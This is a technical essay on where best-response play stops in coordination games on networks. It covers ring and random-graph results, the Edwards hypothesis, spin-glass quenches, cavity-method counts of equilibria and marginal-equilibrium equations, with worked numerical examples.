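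Play on the ring stops early and far from the optimum, as Dall'Asta expects. His claim about thin support fits the ring less well. Each player needs at least one supporter and can have at most two. The average is 1.63, with more than a third of players having one supporter and most having two.

A better order of moves would hardly help, because random order leaves 18.4 per cent of links mixed and no order can leave less than 16.7 per cent. A row of mixed links loses two at a time, so a row with an odd number must keep at least one. In a random start, there is one such row for every six links, which sets the 16.7 per cent limit. The least favourable order, which leaves single mixed links wherever it can, ends at 21.4 per cent.

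The starting profile matters more. De Smedt and colleagues let each link start out mixed with probability p and find that a share p·exp(−2p) stays mixed. This share is largest when p = 1/2, so the random start gives the worst result. Players who start on alternating actions disagree with all their neighbours, yet they finish with only 13.5 per cent of links mixed, because there are no blocks at the start to prevent them from moving.

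### Comparison with a typical equilibrium

A ring has many equilibria, because any profile without adjacent mixed links is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium with b mixed links among n, the n − b links in agreement have n − b gaps between them around the ring, and each gap holds at most one mixed link. The number of such arrangements is close to the binomial coefficient "n − b choose b". The total over all values of b grows like 1.618ⁿ, where 1.618 is the golden ratio, so a ring of 100 players has about 8 × 10²⁰ equilibria.

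Almost all of the equilibria have nearly the same share of mixed links, q. The number of equilibria with a given share is highest when adding one more mixed link would leave that number unchanged. This happens when (1 − 2q)² = q(1 − q), which gives q = (5 − √5)/10, or 27.6 per cent. In an equilibrium picked at random from all of them, 55 per cent of players therefore have only one supporter.

| Profile on the ring | Mixed links | Players with one supporter | Mean support | Mean payoff, share of optimum |
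|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where best response halts | 18.4% | 36.8% | 1.63 | 66% |
| Typical equilibrium | 27.6% | 55.3% | 1.45 | 61% |
| Alternating blocks of two | 50% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| All 0 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 50% |
| All 1 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 100% |

The equilibrium that best response reaches on the ring has more mixed links than the optimum but fewer than most equilibria. With 1,000 players, fewer than one equilibrium in a billion billion has so few. From a typical random start, even the least favourable order of moves leaves only 21.4 per cent of links mixed, compared with 27.6 per cent in a typical equilibrium. The word "superficial" therefore does not fit the ring if it means shallower than equilibria in general.

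### The Edwards hypothesis

One could try to predict where play stops by averaging over all the equilibria. The physicist Sam Edwards proposed a similar approach for sand and other granular materials, which settle into one of very many jammed arrangements. Baule, Morone and colleagues (2016), in *Edwards Statistical Mechanics for Jammed Granular Matter*, quote his assumption that, for grains filling a given volume, "all configurations are equally weighted". Physicists have since applied the idea to other systems that get stuck. The strong form of the Edwards hypothesis is that all blocked states are equally likely. A weaker form assumes this only for blocked states with the same energy, which on the ring means the same number of mixed links.

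The strong form fails on the ring because it predicts that 27.6 per cent of links are mixed, when the actual share is 18.4 per cent. De Smedt and colleagues show that the weaker form also fails, by examining how the states of two links depend on each other at a distance. Under best response, this dependence falls faster than any exponential, roughly as 1/(n + 1)! at a distance of n links. Among equally likely equilibria with the same share of mixed links, it falls only exponentially, and at a distance of ten links it is more than twenty times as strong as under best response.

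Camia (2004), in *A Note on Edwards' Hypothesis for Zero-Temperature Ising Dynamics*, gives a shorter proof that the strong form fails. Take seven players in a row and suppose that the two at each end finish on 1. In equilibrium the three in the middle can then play only 1, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 0. If all equilibria were equally likely, the central player would be on 1 with probability 1/4. Under best response the probability is at least 1/2. It would be exactly 1/2 if nothing were known about the others, and because players imitate one another, learning that some are on 1 can never make it less likely that another is. This test does not rule out the weaker form. The three patterns with the central player on 0 each contain two mixed links, so they are rarer among equilibria with only 18.4 per cent mixed links, and equal weights there put the central player on 1 about 70 per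 cent of the time. (Camia gives 47 per cent, which would be too low, but his formula weights these patterns as if each had one mixed link.)

Camia's argument doesn't need an exact solution, which lets him extend it to square grids and to an infinite tree in which every player has three neighbours and follows the majority. A large random regular graph with K = 3 looks like this tree around almost any player.

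Play does not always end in a state with more support than is typical. De Smedt and colleagues solve another deposition problem, in which particles land one at a time on any empty site that has an empty neighbour. This process also stops when no empty site has an empty neighbour, so its blocked states are the same as those for dimers. But from the same half-filled start, it leaves 30.3 per cent of sites empty, more than the typical 27.6 per cent. A count of equilibria, on a ring or a random network, cannot show whether play will end in a state with more or less support than average.

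*A model of random sequential adsorption on a ladder graph* (2023) reports that the hypothesis fails in most models of this kind. It works better for the granular materials Edwards devised it for. Baule and colleagues cite simulations that support equal weights at the point where a packing jams.

### The same question in a spin glass

The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass is a model of a disordered magnet in which every spin interacts with every other. A random number for each pair determines whether the pair's energy is lower when its two spins match or when they differ, and by how much. No arrangement minimizes the energy of every pair at once, so the total energy has a vast number of local minima.

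In *Quenches in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2024), Erba, Behrens and colleagues simulated up to 40,000 spins that flipped one at a time, always to lower the energy. With a random order of flips, the energy per spin settled at about −0.726, compared with −0.763 at the optimum. Always choosing the flip with the largest gain did slightly worse, at −0.723, while always choosing the smallest gain led to −0.764, which matches the optimum within the margin of error. This improvement could not happen on the ring, where every switch gains the same amount and no order does much better than a random one.

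Eastham, Blythe and colleagues (2006), in *Mechanism for the failure of the Edwards hypothesis*, compared the end points of such runs with the full set of local minima. The runs did not end at the energies where minima are most common. They also ended with very few spins close to flipping, whereas a calculation for typical minima of the same energy gave many. Horner (2007), in *Time Dependent Local Field Distribution and Metastable States in the SK-Spin-Glass*, likewise found that spins close to flipping become rare.

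Eastham and colleagues explain this by the effect of a flip on other spins. An unstable spin is at odds with most of the spins it interacts with, probably including the one that just flipped, so the flip tends to make it more stable. A simple version of this effect occurs on the ring, where each switch gives both neighbours one more supporter. Best response adds support where players most lack it, which helps explain why it ends with fewer marginal players than a typical equilibrium has.

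Baule and colleagues object to part of this evidence. They point out that the calculation for typical minima is valid only at energies above about −0.672, and the runs end below that. The weaker form of the hypothesis therefore remains open for the spin glass. The objection does not affect the results for the ring or the finding that runs end away from the most common energies.

Exact results for the spin glass are much harder to obtain. Liu and Kunisky (*Empirical universality and non-universality of local dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, 2025) knew of no proof that even the largest-gain rule falls short of the optimum. Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues (*Sequential Dynamics in Ising Spin Glasses*, 2025) derived the first exact equations for a close approximation to one-at-a-time updating, but the equations cover a fixed number of passes through the spins and don't extend to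 the point where the spins stop flipping.

### How much depends on the tie rule

Every player at the edge of a block is indifferent, so the result for the ring depends on what indifferent players do. Suppose they choose at random instead of keeping their current action. When a player at the edge of a block changes her action, the mixed link beside her moves one place along the ring. Mixed links therefore move randomly until two are adjacent, and the player between them can remove both by switching. Krapivsky and Luck report that the typical block then grows as the square root of time, without freezing. A finite ring ends in full agreement, after a number of turns per player that grows roughly as the square of the ring's size.

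The players may agree on the worse action. With this tie rule, best response on the ring is the same as copying one of two neighbours at random, which leaves the expected number of players on 1 unchanged at every turn. The chance of ending at all 1 therefore equals the share of players who start on 1. From an even start, half of all runs end at all 1 and half at all 0. The average payoff is 75 per cent of the optimum, only a little above the 66 per cent that players get when the ring freezes.

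Dall'Asta's tie rule, under which indifferent players choose 1, leads to a third outcome. One neighbour on 1 is enough to make a player choose 1, so play reaches the best equilibrium from almost every random start on a large ring, as it does on other networks when θ is below 1/K.

A small change in the threshold has just as large an effect, because it removes the ties. Each player has K = 2 neighbours, so 1/K and 1 − 1/K both equal 1/2, and play ends with everyone playing 1 when θ = 0.49 and everyone playing 0 when θ = 0.51. Unless players have some reason to keep their current action, the ring freezes only when θ is exactly 1/2.

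A small penalty for switching would provide such a reason. A player with one neighbour on each action can gain at most |1 − 2θ| by switching, so a penalty of 0.2 is enough to keep her on her current action for any θ between 0.4 and 0.6. Players who disagree with both neighbours gain at least 0.8 and still switch. The ring freezes with the same 18.4 per cent of links mixed throughout this range.

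## Counting the equilibria on random networks

On the ring we could count equilibria by placing mixed links in the gaps between links in agreement. A random network has no such pattern, because each player's action depends on three or more neighbours, whose actions depend on others, and these chains of dependence eventually form loops. Statistical physicists have approximate ways to count solutions to such problems, and Dall'Asta applies one to the coordination game. The count covers every equilibrium in pure actions, including those that best response never reaches.

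### The lowest and highest equilibria

The minimal and maximal equilibria mark the ends of the range, and they are easy to calculate because one-way play leads to them. Suppose everybody has K neighbours and starts on 0, and players only ever join action 1. Let F(y) be the share of players whose threshold is at most y, and let h be the chance that a given neighbour of a player still on 0 has joined. That neighbour has K − 1 other neighbours. If m of them are on 1, she joins with probability F(m/K), so

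h = Σ C(K − 1, m) hᵐ (1 − h)ᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵐ F(m/K)

where m runs from 0 to K − 1 and C(K − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m neighbours out of K − 1. The smallest solution gives the minimal equilibrium, and a similar sum over all K neighbours turns h into the coordination level ρ. A mirror-image equation for players who drop from all 1 gives the maximal equilibrium.

The formula averages over each player's threshold separately. This works when players can only join, because a player who has joined never reconsiders and her exact threshold has no effect on later play. From a random start, players may join and later drop out, so the thresholds can't be averaged separately.

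If K = 4 and all players have the same threshold θ between 1/4 and 1/2, a neighbour joins when at least two of her other three neighbours have joined, and the formula simplifies to h = 3h² − 2h³. The solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1. Applying the formula repeatedly moves any value below 1/2 towards 0 and any value above it towards 1, so a small disturbance of the all-0 state dies out.

### When a small disturbance spreads

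A disturbance of all 0 can spread only through players who need no more than one neighbour on 1. Dall'Asta calls them pivotal, and in the all-0 equilibrium they are the marginal players. (His strict definition keeps only those in the largest connected group of such players.)

Suppose now that degrees vary, that a share pₖ of players have k neighbours, and that the average degree is z. A link followed from a player who has just joined leads to a player of degree k with probability kpₖ/z, since players with more neighbours are at the end of more links. She joins with probability F(1/k) and has k − 1 further neighbours. Each new joiner therefore brings in, on average,

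Σ pₖ k(k − 1) F(1/k) / z

others, and a cascade can cover a large part of the network when this sum exceeds 1. The sociologist Duncan Watts derived this cascade condition, and Dall'Asta recovers it from the equation for h. On a random regular graph with one threshold, the sum is K − 1 if θ is at most 1/K and zero otherwise. The boundary is therefore at 1/K, the value below which any two neighbours on 1 convert everyone.

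In an Erdős-Rényi network, where every pair of players has the same small chance of a link, the boundary depends on the number of links. With an average degree of 5, the sum is about 1.3 at θ = 0.18 and 0.6 at θ = 0.22. It drops at θ = 0.2 because players with five neighbours stop being pivotal there. If θ stays at 0.18, cascades are possible for average degrees between about 1.02 and 5.8. Below that range the network is too fragmented, and above it too few players have five or fewer neighbours.

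Differences in thresholds also move the boundary. With K = 4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, Dall'Asta finds that cascades begin once the mean threshold falls to about 0.3, compared with 0.25 when all thresholds are equal. At a mean of 0.3, 31 per cent of players need at most one neighbour playing 1, and about one in 740 has a negative threshold and plays 1 unprompted. The sum is then 0.93, slightly too low for a single joiner to start a cascade, but the players who join unprompted are enough to start one.

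### Messages along the links

To find the equilibria between the two ends, Dall'Asta treats each player's best response as a constraint on her own action and her neighbours' actions. A profile is an equilibrium if it satisfies all N constraints, one for each player. The cavity method, which computer scientists call belief propagation, counts such profiles by working along the links. Take two neighbours, i and j, and imagine cutting all of j's links except the one to i. The message ηᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the probability that i plays xᵢ and j plays xⱼ in the network that remains, when everyone except j satisfies her constraint. It has to include both actions because xᵢ may be a best response to one action of j's and not to the other. The messages from i's other neighbours determine it:

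ηᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ∝ e^(εxᵢ) Σ Π ηₖᵢ(xₖ, xᵢ)

The product runs over i's other neighbours k, and the sum runs over the combinations of their actions that make xᵢ a best response. We start from arbitrary values and apply the formula repeatedly until the messages stop changing.

The number ε controls which equilibria dominate the count. At ε = 0 every equilibrium has equal weight, while a positive ε gives more weight to those with more players on 1. For each ε, nearly all the weight falls on equilibria with about the same ρ, so the logarithm of the total weight, divided by the number of players N, is s(ρ) + ερ. Subtracting ερ gives the entropy s(ρ), which means there are about e^(N s(ρ)) equilibria at level ρ. Repeating this for different values of ε traces out the curve s(ρ).

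The method multiplies the messages from different neighbours as if they were independent. This is exact on a tree, because removing player i leaves her neighbours on separate branches. A large random network has so few short loops that it looks like a tree near almost every player. But longer loops remain, and the method assumes that influence fades out along them. This assumption is plausible for many problems, but because the method relies on it, it does not prove the resulting count.

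A negative entropy at a given level is good evidence that there are no equilibria there. *(Dis)assortative Partitions on Random Regular Graphs* (Behrens, Arpino and colleagues, 2022) notes, for a closely related problem, that the method's entropy on these graphs equals the one obtained from the average number of solutions over all random networks, which is an upper bound. If that average is far below one, almost no network has an equilibrium at that level. A positive entropy is weaker evidence that equilibria exist, because a few unusual networks with enormous numbers of them could raise the average.

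### A case that can be worked by hand

Let K = 3 and θ = 0.4. A player needs two neighbours on 1 to play 1 and two on 0 to play 0, so best responses are symmetric in the two actions. The messages at ε = 0 therefore take only two values, u when two linked players i and j choose the same action and v when they choose different ones. If i and j agree, at least one of i's other two neighbours must also match her action, so u is proportional to u² + 2uv. If they disagree, both of the others must match it, so v is proportional to u². The ratio r = v/u then satisfies r = 1/(1 + 2r), which gives r = 1/2. Since the four messages sum to 1, u = 1/3 and v = 1/6.

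The entropy combines a term for each player with a correction for each link, because the player terms count every link twice. The player term is 2(u³ + 3u²v) = 5/27 and the link term is 2(u² + v²) = 5/18. With three links for every two players,

s = log(5/27) − (3/2) log(5/18) = 0.235

which is also the value Behrens and colleagues calculate. A network of 100 players has about 16 billion equilibria, out of roughly 10³⁰ profiles.

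We can use the same messages to calculate how much support players have in a typical equilibrium. The terms u³ and 3u²v, which correspond to players with three and two supporters, are in the ratio 2 to 3. So 40 per cent of players have all three neighbours on their side, and 60 per cent are marginal, with exactly the two they need.

### Equilibria at every level, or a band and an isolated optimum

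For K = 3 and θ = 0.4, Dall'Asta finds that s(ρ) is positive for every ρ strictly between 0 and 1. An equilibrium can therefore have any fraction of players playing 1. Each equilibrium also has many others that differ from it in the actions of only a small share of players.

With K = 4 and θ = 0.35, equilibria with both actions exist only in a band of low and middle values of ρ, separated by a gap from full coordination. Solving the message equations puts the top of the band at about ρ = 0.67, above which the entropy is negative. Dall'Asta found no equilibria above the band on finite networks except the one where every node plays 1, although he warns that strong correlations near the top of the band may make the method less accurate.

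| | K = 3, θ = 0.4 | K = 4, θ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters needed on action 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Supporters needed on action 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Levels with equilibria | 0 to 1 | 0 to about 0.67, and 1 |
| Level with the most equilibria | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Equilibria among 100 players | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 8 × 10⁷ |
| Marginal players in a typical equilibrium | 60% | 55% |

The difference comes from how many supporters a player on 0 needs. When two are enough, a closed loop of players can stay on 0 while everyone else plays 1. Random networks have loops of length about log N, a negligible share of a large population, so equilibria exist right up to full coordination. When each player on 0 needs three supporters, a loop is not enough. Behrens and colleagues point out that any group whose members all have three neighbours inside it must contain at least a fixed share of a large random network, so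 no equilibrium has only a few players on 0. Players on 1 still need only two supporters, so the band extends down to all 0.

Because of the gap, best-response play that stops with more than about two thirds of players on 1 must have reached the optimum. For K = 4 and thresholds between 1/2 and 3/4, the two actions swap roles, so the band of equilibria covers middle and high shares of players on 1, and a gap separates it from the equilibrium where all play 0.

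Dall'Asta also measures the distance from a random profile to the nearest equilibrium. At any given starting level, this distance is a fixed share of the population, so the number of switches players must make before play can stop is proportional to N. "Stopping early" can therefore only mean that each player switches few times.

### Varied thresholds and degrees

When thresholds differ, the messages differ too, so the calculation has to track their whole distribution. Dall'Asta represents this distribution with a large collection of messages. At each step he draws K − 1 messages and a threshold at random, calculates a new message from them, and replaces an old one with it. He repeats this until the distribution settles. A faster alternative, which gives similar results here, is to solve the equations on one large network for many draws of the thresholds.

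For both K = 3 and K = 4, the range of levels with equilibria narrows as the thresholds become more varied. When the spread is very large, nearly all players have thresholds below 0 or above 1, so about half always play 0 and about half always play 1. The range then shrinks towards ρ = 0.5. More varied thresholds therefore remove the worst equilibria, but they also lower the best one, because players who always play 0 make full coordination impossible.

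If degrees vary instead, the players who choose action 1 in the poor equilibria tend to have few neighbours. At θ = 0.18, a player with up to five neighbours needs one of them on 1, a player with six to eleven needs two, and a player with twelve needs three. Small clusters of players with few neighbours can therefore sustain action 1. A well-connected player on 1 would also support many others and might start a cascade, so in equilibria with few players on 1 she mostly plays 0.

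This pattern is even clearer in scale-free networks, where a few players have very many neighbours and most have few. Dall'Asta examined such networks with θ = 0.3, including one of 1,000 players with equilibria at ρ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.3. In these equilibria, almost none of the highly connected players choose 1. Scale-free networks also have more equilibria, spread over a wider range of ρ, than Erdős-Rényi networks of the same size and average degree. Dall'Asta attributes this to the larger share of players with few neighbours in scale-free networks.

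### What changes at the cascade boundary

On a random regular graph with one threshold, equilibria in which both actions are played disappear when θ falls to 1/K. But on Erdős-Rényi networks, where degrees vary, Dall'Asta finds large numbers of poor equilibria on both sides of the cascade boundary. These results are for an average degree of 5 and θ = 0.16, 0.18, 0.2 and 0.22.

Crossing the boundary changes how stable these equilibria are. In the cascade region, a sizeable share of the network belongs to a single connected group of pivotal players. In any equilibrium, either all of this group play 1 or none do, because one member playing 1 would lead her neighbours in the group to play 1, and they would lead theirs. A poor equilibrium in which the group plays 0 can exist as long as no member has a neighbour playing 1. However, if one member switches by mistake and her neighbours revise before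 she switches back, action 1 can spread through the whole group. Dall'Asta reports that best response then quickly reaches the most efficient equilibria.

Outside the cascade region, no such group exists to spread a single mistake, so the poor equilibria are stable against small disturbances. We can therefore use the cascade condition to tell whether play can escape from a poor equilibrium, but not whether one exists.

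### Why the band vanishes on a fully connected network

If all players are neighbours, everyone in a large population sees nearly the same share of others choosing 1. A player chooses 1 if her threshold is at most that share, so the level must satisfy ρ = F(ρ). This equation may have several solutions, but they do not form a continuous band. For finite N, Dall'Asta finds that the levels of equilibria near a solution have a standard deviation proportional to 1/√N.

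Sparse links create the band by letting some pairs of neighbours hold each other on either action. Let F′ be the slope of F at the solution. In a network with a large average degree z, one neighbour's switch changes a player's best response with probability about F′/z. The chance that two linked players both depend on each other in this way is (F′/z)². There are Nz/2 links, so about NF′²/(2z) pairs can hold each other on either action. If each pair can be on 0 or 1 independently, there are roughly 2^(NF′²/(2z)) equilibria, spread over a band whose width is proportional to 1/z. With F′ = 0.5 and z = 10, there is about one such pair for every 80 players.

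Dall'Asta says this estimate holds only when z is large compared with F′, since otherwise one pair's switch may set off others. Even so, the estimate shows that the extra equilibria come from mutual dependence between particular neighbours. A calculation that replaces each player's neighbours with the population average omits this dependence.

### How much support an equilibrium can offer

In the typical equilibria above, about half the players or more are marginal. Behrens and colleagues study a problem that helps to answer whether any equilibrium with both actions has no marginal players. They divide the players of a random regular graph into two non-empty groups and call the division an assortative partition if everyone has at least H neighbours in her own group. If θ = 1/2 and indifferent players keep their current action, the equilibria with both actions are exactly the assortative partitions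 with H equal to K/2, rounded up. If H is one higher, every player has at least one more supporter than she needs, so nobody is marginal.

The cavity method suggests that such well-supported equilibria are absent from typical networks of low degree. For two groups of equal size, the highest possible H is K/2 for even K up to 6 and (K + 1)/2 for odd K from 3 to 29. An H one higher becomes possible at K = 8 for even degrees and K = 31 for odd ones. At K = 6, H = 4 is only narrowly excluded, with an entropy of −0.00013. For large K, the maximum H is about K/2 + 0.176√K. So at θ = 1/2, on a typical network where each player has three to seven neighbours, every equilibrium that divides the players equally has some marginal players.

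Mathematicians have proved some of these predictions. Stiebitz proved that any regular network has a partition if H is one less than K/2 rounded up. A well-known conjecture is that, for H equal to K/2 rounded up, only finitely many regular networks lack a partition for each K. *Partitioning Problems via Random Processes* (Anastos, Cooley and colleagues, 2023) lists the conjecture as known for degrees up to 4 and for degree 6. For other even degrees, Linial and Louis had proved that almost all regular networks have a partition. Anastos and colleagues showed that if a small share of players may fall short, nearly equal groups exist on every large enough network of bounded degree, and a randomized procedure finds them in an expected time proportional to N.

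Progress on networks where each player has five neighbours came from studying the division into equal halves that cuts the fewest links. *Bisection width, max-cut and internal partitions of 5-regular graphs* (2025) shows that on random networks this division almost always cuts fewer than 0.4965 links per player. Each half then has more than twice as many internal links as players, so it must contain a group whose members all have at least three neighbours inside the group. Two such groups are enough to build a partition: outsiders with at least three neighbours on the first group's side join it one at a time, and everyone left over joins the second. *Internal partitions of 5-regular and 8-regular graphs* (Lin and Zeng, 2026) proves that on every network of degree 5 or 8 with at least ten million players, each half of the best division contains such a group, with at least four neighbours inside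 for degree 8.

### Easy and hard equilibria

Finding a partition with H equal to K/2 rounded up also appears to be easy. Behrens and colleagues ran a simple search on ten random networks of 10,000 players for each degree. The search starts with two random groups of equal size and repeatedly swaps two players who have too little support, one from each group.

| Neighbours (K) | Required support (H) | Entropy | Players short of support after the search (median) |
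|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.418 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 3 | −0.032 | 8.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.363 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.023 | 5.3% |
| 12 | 6 | 0.336 | 0.12% |
| 12 | 7 | 0.053 | 3.8% |

For K = 8, partitions should exist for both H = 4 and H = 5. When Behrens and colleagues tried larger networks, the share of players left without enough support kept falling for H = 4 but levelled off for H = 5.

A search that moves one player at a time is closer to best response. In *Majority Dynamics and Internal Partitions of Random Regular Graphs*, Arkhipov (2024) let a randomly chosen player switch whenever most of her neighbours disagreed with her. This is best response at θ = 1/2, with indifferent players staying put. From random starts on large networks, play almost always ended with both actions in use. With 10,000 players who each had five neighbours, a group on one action became self-supporting after about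 3,000 switches. When all players revised at once on networks of odd degree, about half the players kept switching back and forth forever.

The jump in difficulty comes from how far apart the partitions are. Take a player who moves to the other group as one partition changes into another. At most K − H of her neighbours were already in that group, and she needs H there, so at least 2H − K of her neighbours must move with her. When H is K/2 rounded up, 2H − K is 0 or 1, so one player or a pair may be able to move without anyone else. When 2H − K is 3 or more, the players who move form a set in which each has at least three neighbours, and such a set must contain a fixed share of the network. Behrens and colleagues use this to prove that the better-supported partitions are isolated from one another. When 2H − K is exactly 2, a loop of players might be able to move together, but a further cavity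 calculation indicates that these partitions are isolated too.

Every known fast algorithm fails on many other problems with isolated solutions. Behrens and colleagues therefore conjecture that no efficient method can find partitions with H above K/2 rounded up, even where huge numbers of them exist. They also suggest that this may be why glasses and similar materials settle into barely stable states. The failed searches count against a 1988 argument by Treves and Amit, who expected more stable states to be reachable from a larger set of starting points and so easier to find.

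If the conjecture is right, it gives a general reason for part of Dall'Asta's claim. Best response is a fast algorithm, so from a random start it could hardly ever reach an equilibrium with both actions and no marginal players. But the conjecture does not determine how many players are marginal where play stops. For K = 8, the search for H = 5 left about 95 per cent of players with at least five supporters, when four are enough at θ = 1/2. That search did not follow best response or end in an equilibrium, but it shows that giving most players spare support is not hard. The conjecture also does not apply to full agreement, which is trivial to find and leaves nobody marginal at θ = 1/2 if K is at least 3.

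Later proofs cover related cases. *Maximally-stable Local Optima in Random Graphs and Spin Glasses* (2023) establishes a sharp limit on how much support nearly all players can have in sparse random networks, as the networks' degree becomes large. After rescaling, the limit is the same in the fully connected spin glass. Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, proved a version of the conjecture for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. Their result covers algorithms whose output is a polynomial in the interaction strengths, where the polynomial's degree grows more slowly than the number of spins. The probability that such an algorithm finds a state where nearly every spin is stable by a fixed margin goes to zero as the number of spins grows. Theorists often use these polynomials as a stand-in for efficient algorithms, with some known exceptions.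 The proof does not extend to random networks with a fixed number of neighbours.

### What a count cannot show about where play goes

Even with an exact count of the equilibria, we would not know where best response stops, because the number of starting profiles that lead to each equilibrium can differ enormously. With K = 4 and θ = 0.2, for example, a large connected network has only two equilibria, all 0 and all 1. Each adds one to the count, but best response reaches all 1 from almost every random start.

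With θ = 0.35, the imbalance could be in either direction. The state where everyone plays 1 is then just one of tens of millions of equilibria on a network of 100 players, but play still reaches it if nearly everyone starts on 1. The outcome of play depends on the starting level, which has no effect on the entropy curve.

Best-response play need not reach the most numerous equilibria. The Edwards hypothesis gives all equilibria equal weight, and on the ring it predicts too many marginal players. The shares of marginal players found here, 60 per cent for K = 3 and 55 per cent for K = 4, describe typical equilibria, so they provide a benchmark for calling an equilibrium "superficial". If best response favours equilibria with especially thin support, it should end with more marginal players than a typical equilibrium has at the same coordination level. To test this, we have to follow the players'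 switches from the random start.

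## Calculating which equilibrium best response reaches

Dall'Asta gives two ways to calculate the coordination level that best response reaches from a random start. The first, the marginal equilibrium, is a short set of equations based on his idea about thin support. The second, the approximate master equation, tracks play over time and requires no assumptions about support.

### Why a greedy player might end with little support

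Suppose every player has three neighbours and a threshold of 0.35. A player then needs two neighbours on 1 to choose 1 and two on 0 to choose 0. Consider a player on 0 with one neighbour on 1. If a second neighbour switches to 1, she switches too on her next turn. Her payoff would rise from 2 to 3 if the third neighbour also switched, but each player considers only her own payoff, so nobody acts to give a player more neighbours on 1 than she needs.

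When she settles on 1, she also affects her neighbours. A neighbour playing 1 who had only one other neighbour playing 1 now has two, and no longer wants to switch. If she and this neighbour each have just one other supporter, each keeps playing 1 only because the other does. Such pairs can form just as easily on 0, and they are hard to break. In Dall'Asta's account, the network fills up with these pairs long before either action has spread through it.

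However, the argument leaves out that a player who has stopped switching can still gain or lose supporters when her neighbours switch. With K = 3 and an even start, a neighbour who disagrees with her wants to switch if at least one of his other two neighbours also disagrees with him, which has probability 3/4. A neighbour who agrees with her wants to switch only if both of his other neighbours disagree with him, which has probability 1/4. Early in play, then, a disagreeing neighbour is three times as likely to be about to switch as an agreeing one, so support can build up around a player even if she does not switch.

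### The marginal-equilibrium equations

The marginal equilibrium simplifies play by letting each player revise only once, in random order. A player never uses her threshold again after she revises, so it can be averaged over at that moment. The same step worked for one-way play.

Take a player i and one of her neighbours, j, and let m be the number of i's other K − 1 neighbours who play 1. There are three possibilities:

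- If m is already enough for i to choose 1, she plays 1 whatever j does.
- If even m + 1 would not be enough, she plays 0 whatever j does.
- If m is exactly one short, she plays 1 if j does and 0 if j does not.

In the first two cases i's choice is safe with respect to j, and in the third it is conditional on j. A player's choice can be safe with respect to one neighbour and conditional on another. If a player who plays 1 has exactly as many supporters as she needs, her choice is conditional on each of them.

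Let a be the probability that a neighbour plays 1, and b = 1 − a the probability that she plays 0. As before, F(y) is the share of players whose threshold is at most y. The probabilities of the three cases are

P₁ = Σ C(K − 1, m) aᵐ bᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵐ F(m/K)

P₀ = Σ C(K − 1, m) aᵐ bᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵐ [1 − F((m + 1)/K)]

Q = 1 − P₁ − P₀

where P₁ is safe on 1, P₀ is safe on 0 and Q is conditional. Dall'Asta's equations then amount to

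a = (P₁ + Q) / (1 + Q) and b = (P₀ + Q) / (1 + Q)

A conditional player can end on either action, so the equations count her once for each. That is why Q appears in both numerators and why the total is 1 + Q. Since a also appears on the right-hand side, we start from a trial value and recalculate until it settles. The coordination level is then

ρ = Σ C(K, m) aᵐ bᴷ⁻ᵐ F(m/K)

with m now running over all K neighbours. When degrees vary, P₁ and P₀ are averages over the degrees of players found at the end of a link, as in the cascade condition.

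Counting a conditional player for both actions means that she reasons as if her neighbour will match her. This assumption makes no difference for a safe player, and it is always true in equilibrium for a conditional player, because she plays 1 only if her neighbour plays 1 and 0 only if her neighbour plays 0. It therefore lets two dependent neighbours settle on either action, as long as they both choose the same one.

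It can still be wrong, because the player at each end of a link makes a separate assumption. The equations may count i as a player on 1 who relies on j, while j's other neighbours keep j on 0. Dall'Asta acknowledges that the belief may be mistaken and describes the players as optimistic. The cavity method avoids the problem by keeping a separate probability for each combination of the two players' actions. The marginal equations replace these probabilities with the single number a. This makes them much easier to solve, but they do not guarantee that the assumptions at the two ends of a link are consistent.

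### Two networks at θ = 0.35

We can solve the equations by hand for two random regular graphs with the same threshold. First let K = 3. Since θK = 1.05, a player needs two neighbours on 1. With respect to j, she is safe on 1 if both of her other neighbours play 1, safe on 0 if both play 0, and conditional if they differ. So P₁ = a², P₀ = b² and Q = 2ab, which gives

a = (a² + 2ab) / (1 + 2ab)

At a = 1/2, the three probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the right-hand side is (3/4)/(3/2) = 1/2. So a = 1/2 is a solution, and ρ is also 1/2. The values 0 and 1 are solutions too, but only 1/2 is stable. If we start from a = 0.6, the next value is 0.57, and further steps bring it back to 1/2. According to the equations, play therefore stops with half the players on each action.

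Now let K = 4, so that θK = 1.4. A player still needs two neighbours on 1, but she has three neighbours besides j. She is safe on 1 if at least two of them play 1, conditional if exactly one does, and safe on 0 if none does. At a = 1/2, these three cases have probabilities 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. The next value of a is (7/8)/(11/8) = 7/11, or about 0.64. Further steps give 0.76, 0.87, 0.96 and 0.995, and a approaches 1, so the predicted outcome is full coordination.

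| | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| θK | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| Neighbours on 1 needed | 2 | 2 |
| Share of neighbours needed in practice | 67% | 50% |
| Safe on 1, conditional, safe on 0 (at a = 1/2) | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 3/8, 1/8 |
| Predicted ρ | 1/2 | 1 |

The nominal threshold is the same in both networks, but the number of neighbours required, 1.05 or 1.4, must be rounded up to 2. That is two-thirds of the neighbours of a player who has three, but only half of the neighbours of a player who has four. With K = 3, every threshold above 1/3 and below 2/3 gives the same best responses, so θ = 0.35 is no more favourable to action 1 than θ = 0.5. Lowering θ slightly to 0.33 would make one neighbour enough, and play would then reach the best equilibrium. When all players share a threshold, comparing it with 1/2 can therefore be misleading unless we also know the degree.

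A separate argument confirms the result for K = 4. Suppose everyone who wants to drop to 0 does so before anyone joins, which is the least favourable order for action 1. From an even start on a large network, the equations for one-way play show that about a quarter of the players remain on 1 when the drops end. Applying the same method to the joiners shows that these players are enough to bring in nearly everyone else. As there are no equilibria between about ρ = 0.67 and full coordination, play must end at all 1. Every other order is more favourable to action 1, so play must end at all 1 in those cases too.

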